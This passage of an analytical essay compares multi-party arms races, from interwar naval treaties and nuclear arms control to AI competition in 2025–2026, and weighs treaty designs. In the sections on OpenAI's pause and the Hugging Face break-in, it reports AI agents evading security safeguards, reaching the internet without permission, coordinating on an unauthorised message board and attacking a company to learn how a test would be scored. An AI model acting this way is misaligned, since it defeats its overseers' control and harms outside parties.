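France and Italy stayed outside the 1930 limits on smaller ships. Italy would accept any limit as long as France had the same one, and France refused to be Italy's equal. Their quarrel mattered in the Pacific because Britain wanted a fleet equal to Japan's plus that of the strongest European navy. If Italy built more, France might follow, and Britain would then need more ships than the treaty allowed it. In Hall's account, a change in any of the five navies affected the other four, and Britain linked the European group to the Pacific one.

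The negotiators had foreseen that outsiders might threaten the treaty, so they included an "escalator clause." It let a member exceed its limit if an outsider's naval building threatened its security, and the other members could then raise their own limits in proportion. Britain never invoked the clause in response to French and Italian building because it feared destroying the balance with Japan and the United States.

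Japan ended the naval treaty system. Many of its naval officers had resented their country's lower ratio since 1922, as both a danger and an insult. Prime Minister Hamaguchi won approval for the 1930 treaty, but an assassin shot him weeks later, and he eventually died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaty gradually drove its supporters out of influential navy posts. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaties, then demanded equality with Britain and the United States and walked out of the next London conference in January 1936.

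Economic thinking had also changed. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that governments in the 1920s expected spending less on arms to make them richer, but by the mid-1930s they expected warship orders to revive their economies. In terms of the earlier games, the payoff from restraint had fallen, so agreement would have been harder even if Japan had trusted its rivals.

Britain tried to preserve some naval arms limitation by getting European navies to agree, one at a time, to limits on the size of ships and guns. The Soviet Union wanted nine or ten large cruisers. British officials expected Germany, and perhaps Japan, to build more in response, and France, Italy and the United States to follow. The eventual deal allowed the Soviet Union seven and Germany five, and let the Soviet Union mount larger guns. It exempted the Soviet Far Eastern fleet because Japan would accept no limits. Hall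 concludes that these agreements had no effect on what their signatories built. A coalition that relaxes its terms to gain each new member can end up with terms that restrain no one.

The idea of a coalition that wins over a third party with concessions fits the order of events well, since Japan joined when Britain and the United States agreed and did not when they quarrelled. It fits less well in other ways. Britain was still Japan's ally when the Washington conference opened, and had to bargain to keep its battlecruiser *Hood*, so the coalition formed during the talks rather than before them. The concession also changed the balance of power, because the promise on bases helped to give Japan control of the western Pacific. When Japan began expanding in China in 1931, Hall writes, the Western powers found that the treaties restrained them more than they restrained Japan.

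### Three nuclear powers and a treaty for two

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined, and it built many such missiles. According to Zagare, the United States withdrew in August 2019 because the treaty prevented it from placing similar missiles in Asia to offset China's. The United States soon called for a treaty covering all three countries. Some critics saw this as a way to undermine New START, the remaining nuclear arms treaty with Russia, and others thought it unrealistic.

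The effects of the withdrawal extended beyond China. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines. In August 2025 Russia ended its own moratorium on deploying such missiles, citing American deployments in Asia as well as Europe. American missiles meant to counter China had thus given Russia a reason, or perhaps only an excuse, to end its moratorium.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead, and his administration wanted China in it.

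China refused to join nuclear arms talks while its arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Independent estimates in 2025 gave China about 600 warheads and the other two more than 5,000 each, including retired ones. Japan faced a similar problem in the naval talks of 1921. A fixed ratio would make China's inferiority permanent. An equal limit would either let China build far more weapons or require the other two to give up most of theirs.

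### Matching two rivals at once

Some American strategists want forces large enough to deal with Russia and China together. If that means matching their combined numbers, Russia could want to match the United States and China for the same reason. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the sizes of the three arsenals. The two aims are:

*A* ≥ *B* + *C*

*B* ≥ *A* + *C*

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2*C*, so both states can succeed only if the third has no weapons. If all three try, they can succeed only by disarming completely.

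In the example below, the two larger states start with 1,500 warheads each and take turns matching their rivals. The third state has 500 and never adds more.

| | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| *A* matches the other two | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| *B* matches the other two | 2,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| *A* responds | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| *B* responds | 3,000 | 3,500 | 500 |

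The race has no end, even though *C* does nothing. Without *C*, both would have been satisfied at the start.

Governments can avoid this problem by not insisting on equal numbers. As Jervis observed, a state need not match a rival's submarine-launched missiles. If 200 warheads on its submarines will deter one rival, 400 would let it retaliate against that rival and still deter a second.

A state that wants to be able to destroy its rivals' missiles before they are launched needs enough warheads to target all of them. China has built roughly 300 new missile silos since about 2020. If American planners assigned two warheads to each, they would want about 600 more, and Russia would have to consider that those warheads could also reach Russian silos. An arms competition may therefore depend more on what each government wants its weapons to do than on how many governments are competing.

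### China, India and Pakistan

Arms competition can also spread from one pair of rivals to another. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in May 1998, when its prime minister cited the threat from China in a letter to the American president. Pakistan carried out its own tests later that month, having started its weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971.

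The chain of rivalries linking Pakistan, India, China and the United States makes an agreement between any two of them difficult. India could more easily accept an arsenal equal to Pakistan's if it didn't also have to deter China, which in turn compares its forces with those of the United States. Pakistan has no direct quarrel with China, which helped Pakistan's nuclear programme, but China's arsenal gives India a reason to keep weapons that Pakistan fears.

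But each reaction in the chain isn't necessarily larger than the one before it. In 2025, India had an estimated 180 warheads and Pakistan an estimated 170. India had less than a third as many as China and had not tried to match it. India openly declared that it had nuclear weapons more than thirty years after China's first test. Prestige and domestic politics also influenced its decisions. The chain explains why India would want nuclear weapons better than it explains how many India built or when.

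### Treaties with many members

Countries have reached large agreements despite these difficulties. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Most of the prohibited tests could be detected from outside the testing country, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

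The three also gave up little by signing, because the treaty left out underground tests and they could keep developing weapons. More than 100 countries signed within months. Most had no weapons to test, and all of them gained from less radioactive fallout. France and China refused, and China tested its first weapon, above ground, the following year. The signatories still benefited from their own restraint, like a coalition whose members gain from cooperating even if some parties stay out. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980.

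The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave its members very unequal duties. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, which could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members had to agree not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. In return they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons.

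The United States and the Soviet Union were worried about different rivals, but both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. American protection made it easier for West Germany and Japan to do without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept its own allies from building them. Together with Britain, the two powers also said they intended to seek immediate help through the United Nations for any non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty threatened with a nuclear attack. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Zagare lists the treaty among agreements that rested on a considerable common interest. However, members without such protectors had less reason to feel safe.

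Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike in the coalition in Schofield's model, the United States and the Soviet Union rewarded other countries for holding back while both continued to arm. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Nearly every other country remains a member, so the unequal terms didn't prevent a large agreement, although many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

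### From warships and warheads to AI

These cases show that three rivals can limit their main weapons, that outsiders can weaken an agreement by alarming one of its members, and how each came about. They can't establish how often either happens, because there are few of them and the four naval conferences were one connected sequence rather than separate trials. Historians also write more about famous races and treaties than about races that never began.

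The cases also do not show what would have happened without arms control treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably accounts for some of the difference, but many of its members might never have built a weapon anyway.

AI also differs from the weapons in these cases. Hall thinks warships suited treaties unusually well because they were easy to measure, hard to hide and slow to build, and could not be converted to other uses. Warheads are easier to hide, but inspectors can count the missiles and bombers that carry them. AI software has none of these advantages, although large data centres have some. Countries could still cheat on ships. Japan declared certain cruisers at 10,000 tons that reportedly displaced about 3,000 more, so a correct count of ships could still understate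 the size of a fleet.

Warships took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond. In 1889 Hamilton expected a first-class battleship to take three and a half to four years, and Britain built faster than France. If one country broke a naval treaty, the others could start building before the new ships were ready. An AI developer can train and deploy a more capable model in much less time, and once someone has stolen or published a model, others can copy it almost immediately.

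Governments owned the warships and warheads they agreed to scrap, so they could order it done. Private firms own many of the most capable AI systems and earn money from them. A government that agreed to limit AI would first have to impose the limits on its own companies, some of which operate in several countries. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are a closer precedent than the naval conferences, because they cover civilian nuclear plants whose owners have legitimate reasons to keep running them.

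## What the AI competition of 2025 and 2026 shows

Because the AI race is still going on, the evidence is mostly what firms and governments publish and what outsiders can see them do, rather than the cabinet papers and intercepted cables available to historians of the naval races. Firms and governments talk about their rivals constantly, but it is harder to find one that visibly changed its conduct because of a rival, and harder still to show that the number of rivals mattered.

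### Who is competing

Observers disagree on how many competitors there are. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions and a changing group of dozens in China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest labs. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also called xAI. The Chinese ones include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot.

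Chinese firms have far fewer resources than American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the measure. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6 per cent behind in performance in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. The gap sounds larger when measured in time. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about where American ones were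 six and a half months earlier. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the gap might grow to nine months, citing, among other reasons, American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

A gap of several months can also be a gap of a few per cent. Suppose the best American model scores 150 on some index and the top score rises by 15 points a year. A rival six months behind would score 142.5, which is 5 per cent lower. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a gap that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, but Bloomberg Intelligence later reported an average gap of more than 10 per cent. Either the gap widened again or the two sources measured different things.

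A firm can also lose customers to a rival that never catches up. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models built an online coffee shop from the same instructions, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, although OpenAI's budget model was nearly as cheap at $4.35. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

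Other governments are joining the competition largely because they fear depending on the two leaders. Semafor reports this fear in Europe, which has no firms at the cutting edge. Chatham House, a think tank in London, finds that industries developing AI for both civilian and military use are growing in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. Defence spending has reached a level not seen since the early Cold War, and a growing share of it goes to AI. Chatham House thinks this money could help smaller countries compete, as military contracts once helped Silicon Valley, but calls this forecast speculative.

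India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all nominated experts to advise on the second *International AI Safety Report*. This shows that they are interested in international assessments of AI, but not how close any of them is to building a leading system. The estimates of how far China is behind the leading systems don't cover these four countries, so there is no common scale for comparing them with China.

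Smaller countries may also be in a different race. Chatham House separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries have better prospects in the last two. A government that mainly wants its hospitals and factories to use AI adds a competitor for customers, but not another party that might lose control of a superintelligence.

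### Firms inside countries that also compete

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic were among them. According to the statement, each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

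The two pressures depend on each other. If one American firm slows, another may overtake it. A law could hold all of them to the same pace, but the government would then worry about Chinese firms, which the law wouldn't bind. A government that wants restraint also has to get it from the firms that own the models. Chatham House describes American AI companies seeking defence contracts and presenting themselves as serving national aims. The more a country's armed forces rely on a firm, the more reluctant its government may be to slow that firm.

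Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, divided the problem in a similar way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators the same access as employees, then that firms in democratic countries agree on limits on the pace of AI progress, and finally that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Some agreements between firms would be legally difficult without government support.

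How much the firms could slow down would depend on China. Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model can take only as much care as its lead over the next team allows. If the American lead is six and a half months, a six-week delay by every American firm would use up about a fifth of it. The lead might shrink by less than that, because Chinese firms that learn from American models would have less to learn from.

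Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against theft and distillation, to keep the lead large, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The restrictions could contribute to a security dilemma. They would give the United States time to be careful, but China could see them as an attempt to keep it behind permanently and speed up its own development in response.

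Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier add to the fear of China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If every Chinese success makes Americans want a larger lead, they will never feel safe enough to slow down.

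Her argument is about psychology and rests partly on conversations, but it fits at least one prominent official. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei thinks a lead of that size gives the United States room to slow down, whereas Sacks took it as a reason to keep going.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

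The clearest written evidence that a firm takes account of its rivals is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

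Suppose a firm will pause only if it is well ahead of its rivals. This condition is harder to meet when there are more rivals, because the firm has to be well ahead of the best of them. If every firm adopted the rule, at most one could meet the condition at any time, and none could while the top two were level. A new competitor close to the front could therefore prevent a pause that would otherwise have happened. This is an inference from the rule's wording, and nobody has observed it happening.

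Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the new rule required of a company without a clear lead. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

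So a leading firm did slow down, to some extent, without waiting for the others. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. The company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it could afford a delay better than most. It may also have believed it had the lead its policy requires. Six weeks is too short to show how much restraint competition would allow, and rivals' reactions would take longer to appear.

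In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Extra competitors could help here, because a practice that attracts good researchers puts pressure on every company that wants to hire them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his account of his own company, so it shows little more than that the mechanism is plausible.

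### Words and deeds

Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September. Berkowitz reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give evaluators employee-like access. This is the event of these two years that looks most like one firm matching another's restraint.

However, OpenAI had matched the easiest part of the plan, which was to let inspectors in. A firm can do that without slowing down. Musk also backed Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Much of the race would continue under that approach, because firms can use their best systems privately to build the next ones.

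Even the pledge on evaluators has proved hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but says that neither gives evaluators everything an employee would see. One reason is that the labs have trade secrets to protect, so competition may be limiting the inspections meant to make it safer.

OpenAI's largest act of restraint was a reaction to its own failure, not to a rival. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that firms that take longer over safety don't fall behind. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would make this complaint, but so would a firm that simply wanted rules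 to bind its competitors.

In its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also defends competition, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Most of the race models include only the danger of an extra competitor, not these benefits.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. In the same remarks, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports, he said Meta had held back its Muse model for safety and security reasons. Meta's conduct in September, apart from its stated position, looked much like that of the companies that had called for a slowdown.

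President Trump refused more firmly. Two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Huamani and Chan point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that leading labs could slow down whenever they liked, but that the White House, anxious to stay ahead of China, has encouraged them to keep competing.

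El Financiero judged in October that Beijing seemed no more willing than Washington to slow down. This was a newspaper's impression, and the Chinese government had agreed in September to talks with the United States about AI. China Daily treated the shrinking gap as an achievement shared by a growing group of Chinese developers. Such pride would fit a government that wants to win a race, but a state newspaper might write the same about any successful industry.

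Commercial and security motives are just as hard to separate on the American side. Semafor reports that after a powerful Chinese model became available for anyone to download, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington to restrict the use of such models in the United States. They may have feared what criminals or a hostile government could do with the models, but they may also have wanted to limit cheaper competition. Kimi K3 did the coffee-shop job for about a quarter of Fable 5's price.

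### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored.

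Hugging Face suffered the break-in even though it had no control over how carefully OpenAI ran its test. The incident illustrates the problem described in the public-good models, in which one party bears the burden of precautions that protect others. The harm was small, and Amodei stresses that nobody was hurt, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

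Identifying the attacker also took time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Taylor's repeated game assumed instant detection, but OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own accident, even though it could search its own records. A rival trying to check on a secret training run would not have that access.

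These facts do not show that OpenAI skimped on safety to get ahead. A firm with no competitors could also have set up the test badly. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests a weakness that many developers share. If so, the labs' chances of failure are not independent.

The incident did change what rivals said. Amodei says the incident and AI's growing ability to help build its successors were the two developments that convinced him the industry had to slow down. He thinks every leading company should act as though the incident had been its own failure. A lab can learn from a competitor's accident without suffering one itself, so here too safety knowledge spills over from one party to the rest.

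### Who does the safety work

The second *International AI Safety Report* is a public good, since any government or firm can read it free of charge. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided its secretariat. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that reviewed it, along with LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list, though China nominated an expert to the advisory panel.

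This evidence is not enough to call the absent firms free riders. Reviewing a report takes very few resources, and a firm might stay away because nobody asked it to take part or because it disagreed with the project. To identify free riding, a researcher would need to know what each firm spends on safety, which of its rivals' published methods it uses, and what it would have done if its rivals had published nothing.

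Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but these plans don't measure how much safety work the companies do. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and kept its own policy alongside it. He expects that a company could make a required risk report look better than its practice if it wanted to.

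Figures for how much effort companies put into safety are rarer and come from the companies themselves. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Without the same figures for its competitors, nobody can tell whether they responded by doing more of this work or by leaving it to Anthropic.

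Amodei hopes that rivals will use Anthropic's published safety methods. The company may also gain from publishing them, because its reputation helps it recruit, much as Portugal gained from the army that also strengthened NATO. Distillation, by contrast, lets a developer benefit from a rival's spending on capability, which shrinks the leader's advantage without making either party safer.

### Is the race only a story?

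Several critics think talk of a race causes much of the harm. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but the ban never became law. Abiri thinks such arguments survive because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories.

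In June 2026 the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University published a set of essays making a related case. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes the project's director, Verity Harding, who calls the race between the United States and China a self-fulfilling prophecy. She argues that leaders who believe in a finish line will refuse to slow down or help anyone else, even though nobody knows where it is. The economist Diane Coyle adds that the race metaphor harms middle-sized powers by making their choices about AI look like taking sides.

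A race that begins with a mistaken belief is still a race, because governments act on mistaken beliefs too, as they did before 1914. Changing what everyone expects could end the race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the Cambridge critics, in calling the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, are in effect assuming that the parties are playing an assurance game.

Knowing who benefits from the story of a race with China also does little to settle whether it is true, because an argument can serve the person making it and still be right. Firms gain if fear of China keeps regulators away. But established firms might also gain from a slowdown if its rules were too expensive for newcomers to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

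The more important disagreement is about what a short lead is worth. Abiri argues that rivals catch up within months, so it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for temporary speed. Sacks starts from a similar lead but wants to hurry. He would have the better case if a lead of a few months let a developer build successors that nobody could catch. If there is no finish line, as Harding says, the leader will have to defend its position again next year. So far no developer has turned a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, but that doesn't rule this out for more capable systems. Abiri also argues that good regulation needn't slow innovation, but much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

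### Too many changes at once

The closest thing to a test of how a new competitor affects the race came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. If new rivals make existing ones race harder, American spending should have held steady or grown. Chatham House reports that large American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure that year.

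But the American firms might have built those data centres even without DeepSeek, because customers wanted more AI. DeepSeek had also found ways to do more with fewer chips, and published its models for others to study. Because the American firms gained a new rival and new technical knowledge at the same time, any change in their behaviour could be a response to either.

The effect of having more competitors is hard to isolate anywhere in this period because other things changed at the same time. Between early 2025 and late 2026, more Chinese firms came close to the frontier, models became more dangerous, AI began to speed up its own development, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Leading firms called for restraint when they had more close competitors than before, which is the opposite of what most of the theory predicts. The Hugging Face incident may explain that, but nobody can test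 this by repeating September 2026 with two firms instead of five.

Some mechanisms are nevertheless visible. Anthropic made pausing depend on its competitors' position, OpenAI copied a rival's undemanding pledge within hours, and one developer's accident harmed a company outside its control. The record is also consistent with skimping on safety, free riding and a security dilemma between governments, but it does not prove any of them. Proof would require evidence of why each party acted as it did, since ordinary mistakes, undisclosed safety work and the wish to sell more AI could all produce the same record.

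Even a sudden drop in the number of competitors might not ease the security dilemma. El Financiero reports that the Trump administration could ban Chinese models. A ban would remove several competitors from the American market, but those firms would keep building models elsewhere, and the Chinese government would have a new grievance.

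## What several competitors imply for arms control

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be or how fast anyone may build one. Governments that wanted such a treaty would face choices that two rivals never have to make, including who signs first, how many members are enough, and what happens to a country that stays out. A clause that settles one of these questions can make another much easier or harder to settle.

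### Two countries first, or everyone at once

A treaty between the United States and China that other countries joined later would be the quickest to negotiate. Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, and their governments could jointly press other countries to join, as Britain and the United States pressed Japan in 1921.

The drawback of a two-country treaty is that outsiders gain on the members. The members would probably insist on a right to speed up if a third country came close, as the naval powers did, and that would weaken the treaty from the start. Countries that joined later would also have had no say in the terms. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*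 (2026) quotes Jonathan Eyal, of a London think tank, as saying that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Governments in Delhi or Paris might feel the same about an AI treaty drafted in Washington and Beijing.

Even the great powers disagree about who should accept limits first. China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts in their much larger nuclear arsenals before it accepts any limit, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. In AI, China could demand that the United States, which has roughly 16 times as much computing power, make cuts first, and smaller countries could then demand the same of both. If every country waits for those ahead of it, only the leader can start, and it has the most to lose by doing so.

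Negotiating with every country at once can give the most reluctant one a veto. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met under a United Nations convention on conventional arms to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for more talks and three voted against. One of the three was Russia, which can block any agreement in the expert group because the group decides by consensus. The supporters could write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

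The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI in 2025. Every member country can join the dialogue, but both exclude military uses and neither can make binding rules.

### Waiting until enough have joined

A treaty can include a rule that it binds no one until a set number of parties have joined. A government can then sign without fear of being the only one to restrain itself. The table applies this rule to five parties and shows what happens if exactly the required number join. It uses the payoffs from Zagare's game, in which each party that restrains itself produces a benefit of 2 for the group and gives up 1 itself.

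| Members required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Chance the treaty starts if each party is 90% likely to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 5 | 1 | – | 59% |

If all five must join, no party can free ride, because if one refuses, everybody races and it gets 0 instead of 1. But any one of them can stop the treaty, out of hostility or because its parliament won't approve. If three are enough, the treaty can survive two refusals, but each party has a reason to be one of the two that refuse. The 90 per cent in the last column is therefore least believable in the top row.

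The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of requiring too many countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, but eight, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed only 11 countries, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in 1989, and every country eventually joined.

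An AI treaty's threshold for taking effect could be based on the ratifying countries' share of computing power rather than their number. But between the United States and China, the United States currently has about 94 per cent of the computing power, so it could meet almost any such threshold without China. To make both countries' ratification necessary, the clause would have to name them. Each could then block the treaty or demand concessions in return for ratifying it.

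### Paying for restraint with technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In a 2022 draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager explore a similar bargain for technology races, in which a leader shares knowledge with rivals that agree to stop racing. This can suit both sides because the leader no longer has to hurry and the laggard trades a small chance of winning for a more certain benefit.

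The number of laggards affects the concessions needed for an arms control agreement. In this example, winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and the danger of a race reduces every party's payoff by 1. The leader is three times as likely to win as any one laggard.

In a race between a leader and a single laggard, the leader expects 7 and the laggard expects 3. If the laggard drops out, the danger disappears and the leader is certain to get 10, while the laggard keeps only 2. The laggard therefore needs at least 1 in compensation to drop out, and the leader would offer up to 3.

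With three laggards, the leader expects only 5 from a race, so it has more reason to compensate all of them for not racing. But once two have accepted, the third can refuse and race the leader alone, with the same expected payoff of 3 as before. Each laggard can therefore hold out for 1 point, and the leader gives up 3 in total. If a threshold clause makes the deal take effect only when all three accept, a laggard that refuses ends up in a four-way race, where it expects just 2.33. Each should then settle for a third of a point, so the leader gives up 1 point in total instead of 3, provided the laggards believe it would really abandon the deal over one refusal.

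Choosing which technology to share is hard, because it may help the recipient race. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country leading in AI could keep its models on its own servers and let other countries use them over the internet, for example for drug research. It could then cut off a country that broke its commitments, but countries might not value the offer much if they could lose access.

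Chip sales suggest that the worry about depending on a rival is real. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that China is probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China is giving up better chips now to avoid depending on a rival later. An offer of technology would have to overcome the same reluctance.

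Safety methods are less risky to share. Bessent expected American and Chinese officials to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These methods are useful, but gaining them is only a small incentive to give up a race. In some of the race models, safer technology also gives rivals a reason to deploy it sooner.

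### Shutting out those who refuse

Members can also penalize countries that stay outside. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade them with. In the five-party example, a country facing a coalition of three gets 1.2 by staying out and 0.6 by joining. Exclusion would have to reduce its payoff by more than 0.6 to make joining the better choice.

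Members of an arms control agreement could penalize outsiders by withholding advanced chips or access to rich markets. Chips are the obvious choice because few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Both penalties work only if every important supplier or customer takes part, and an outsider with one willing seller can avoid most of the penalty.

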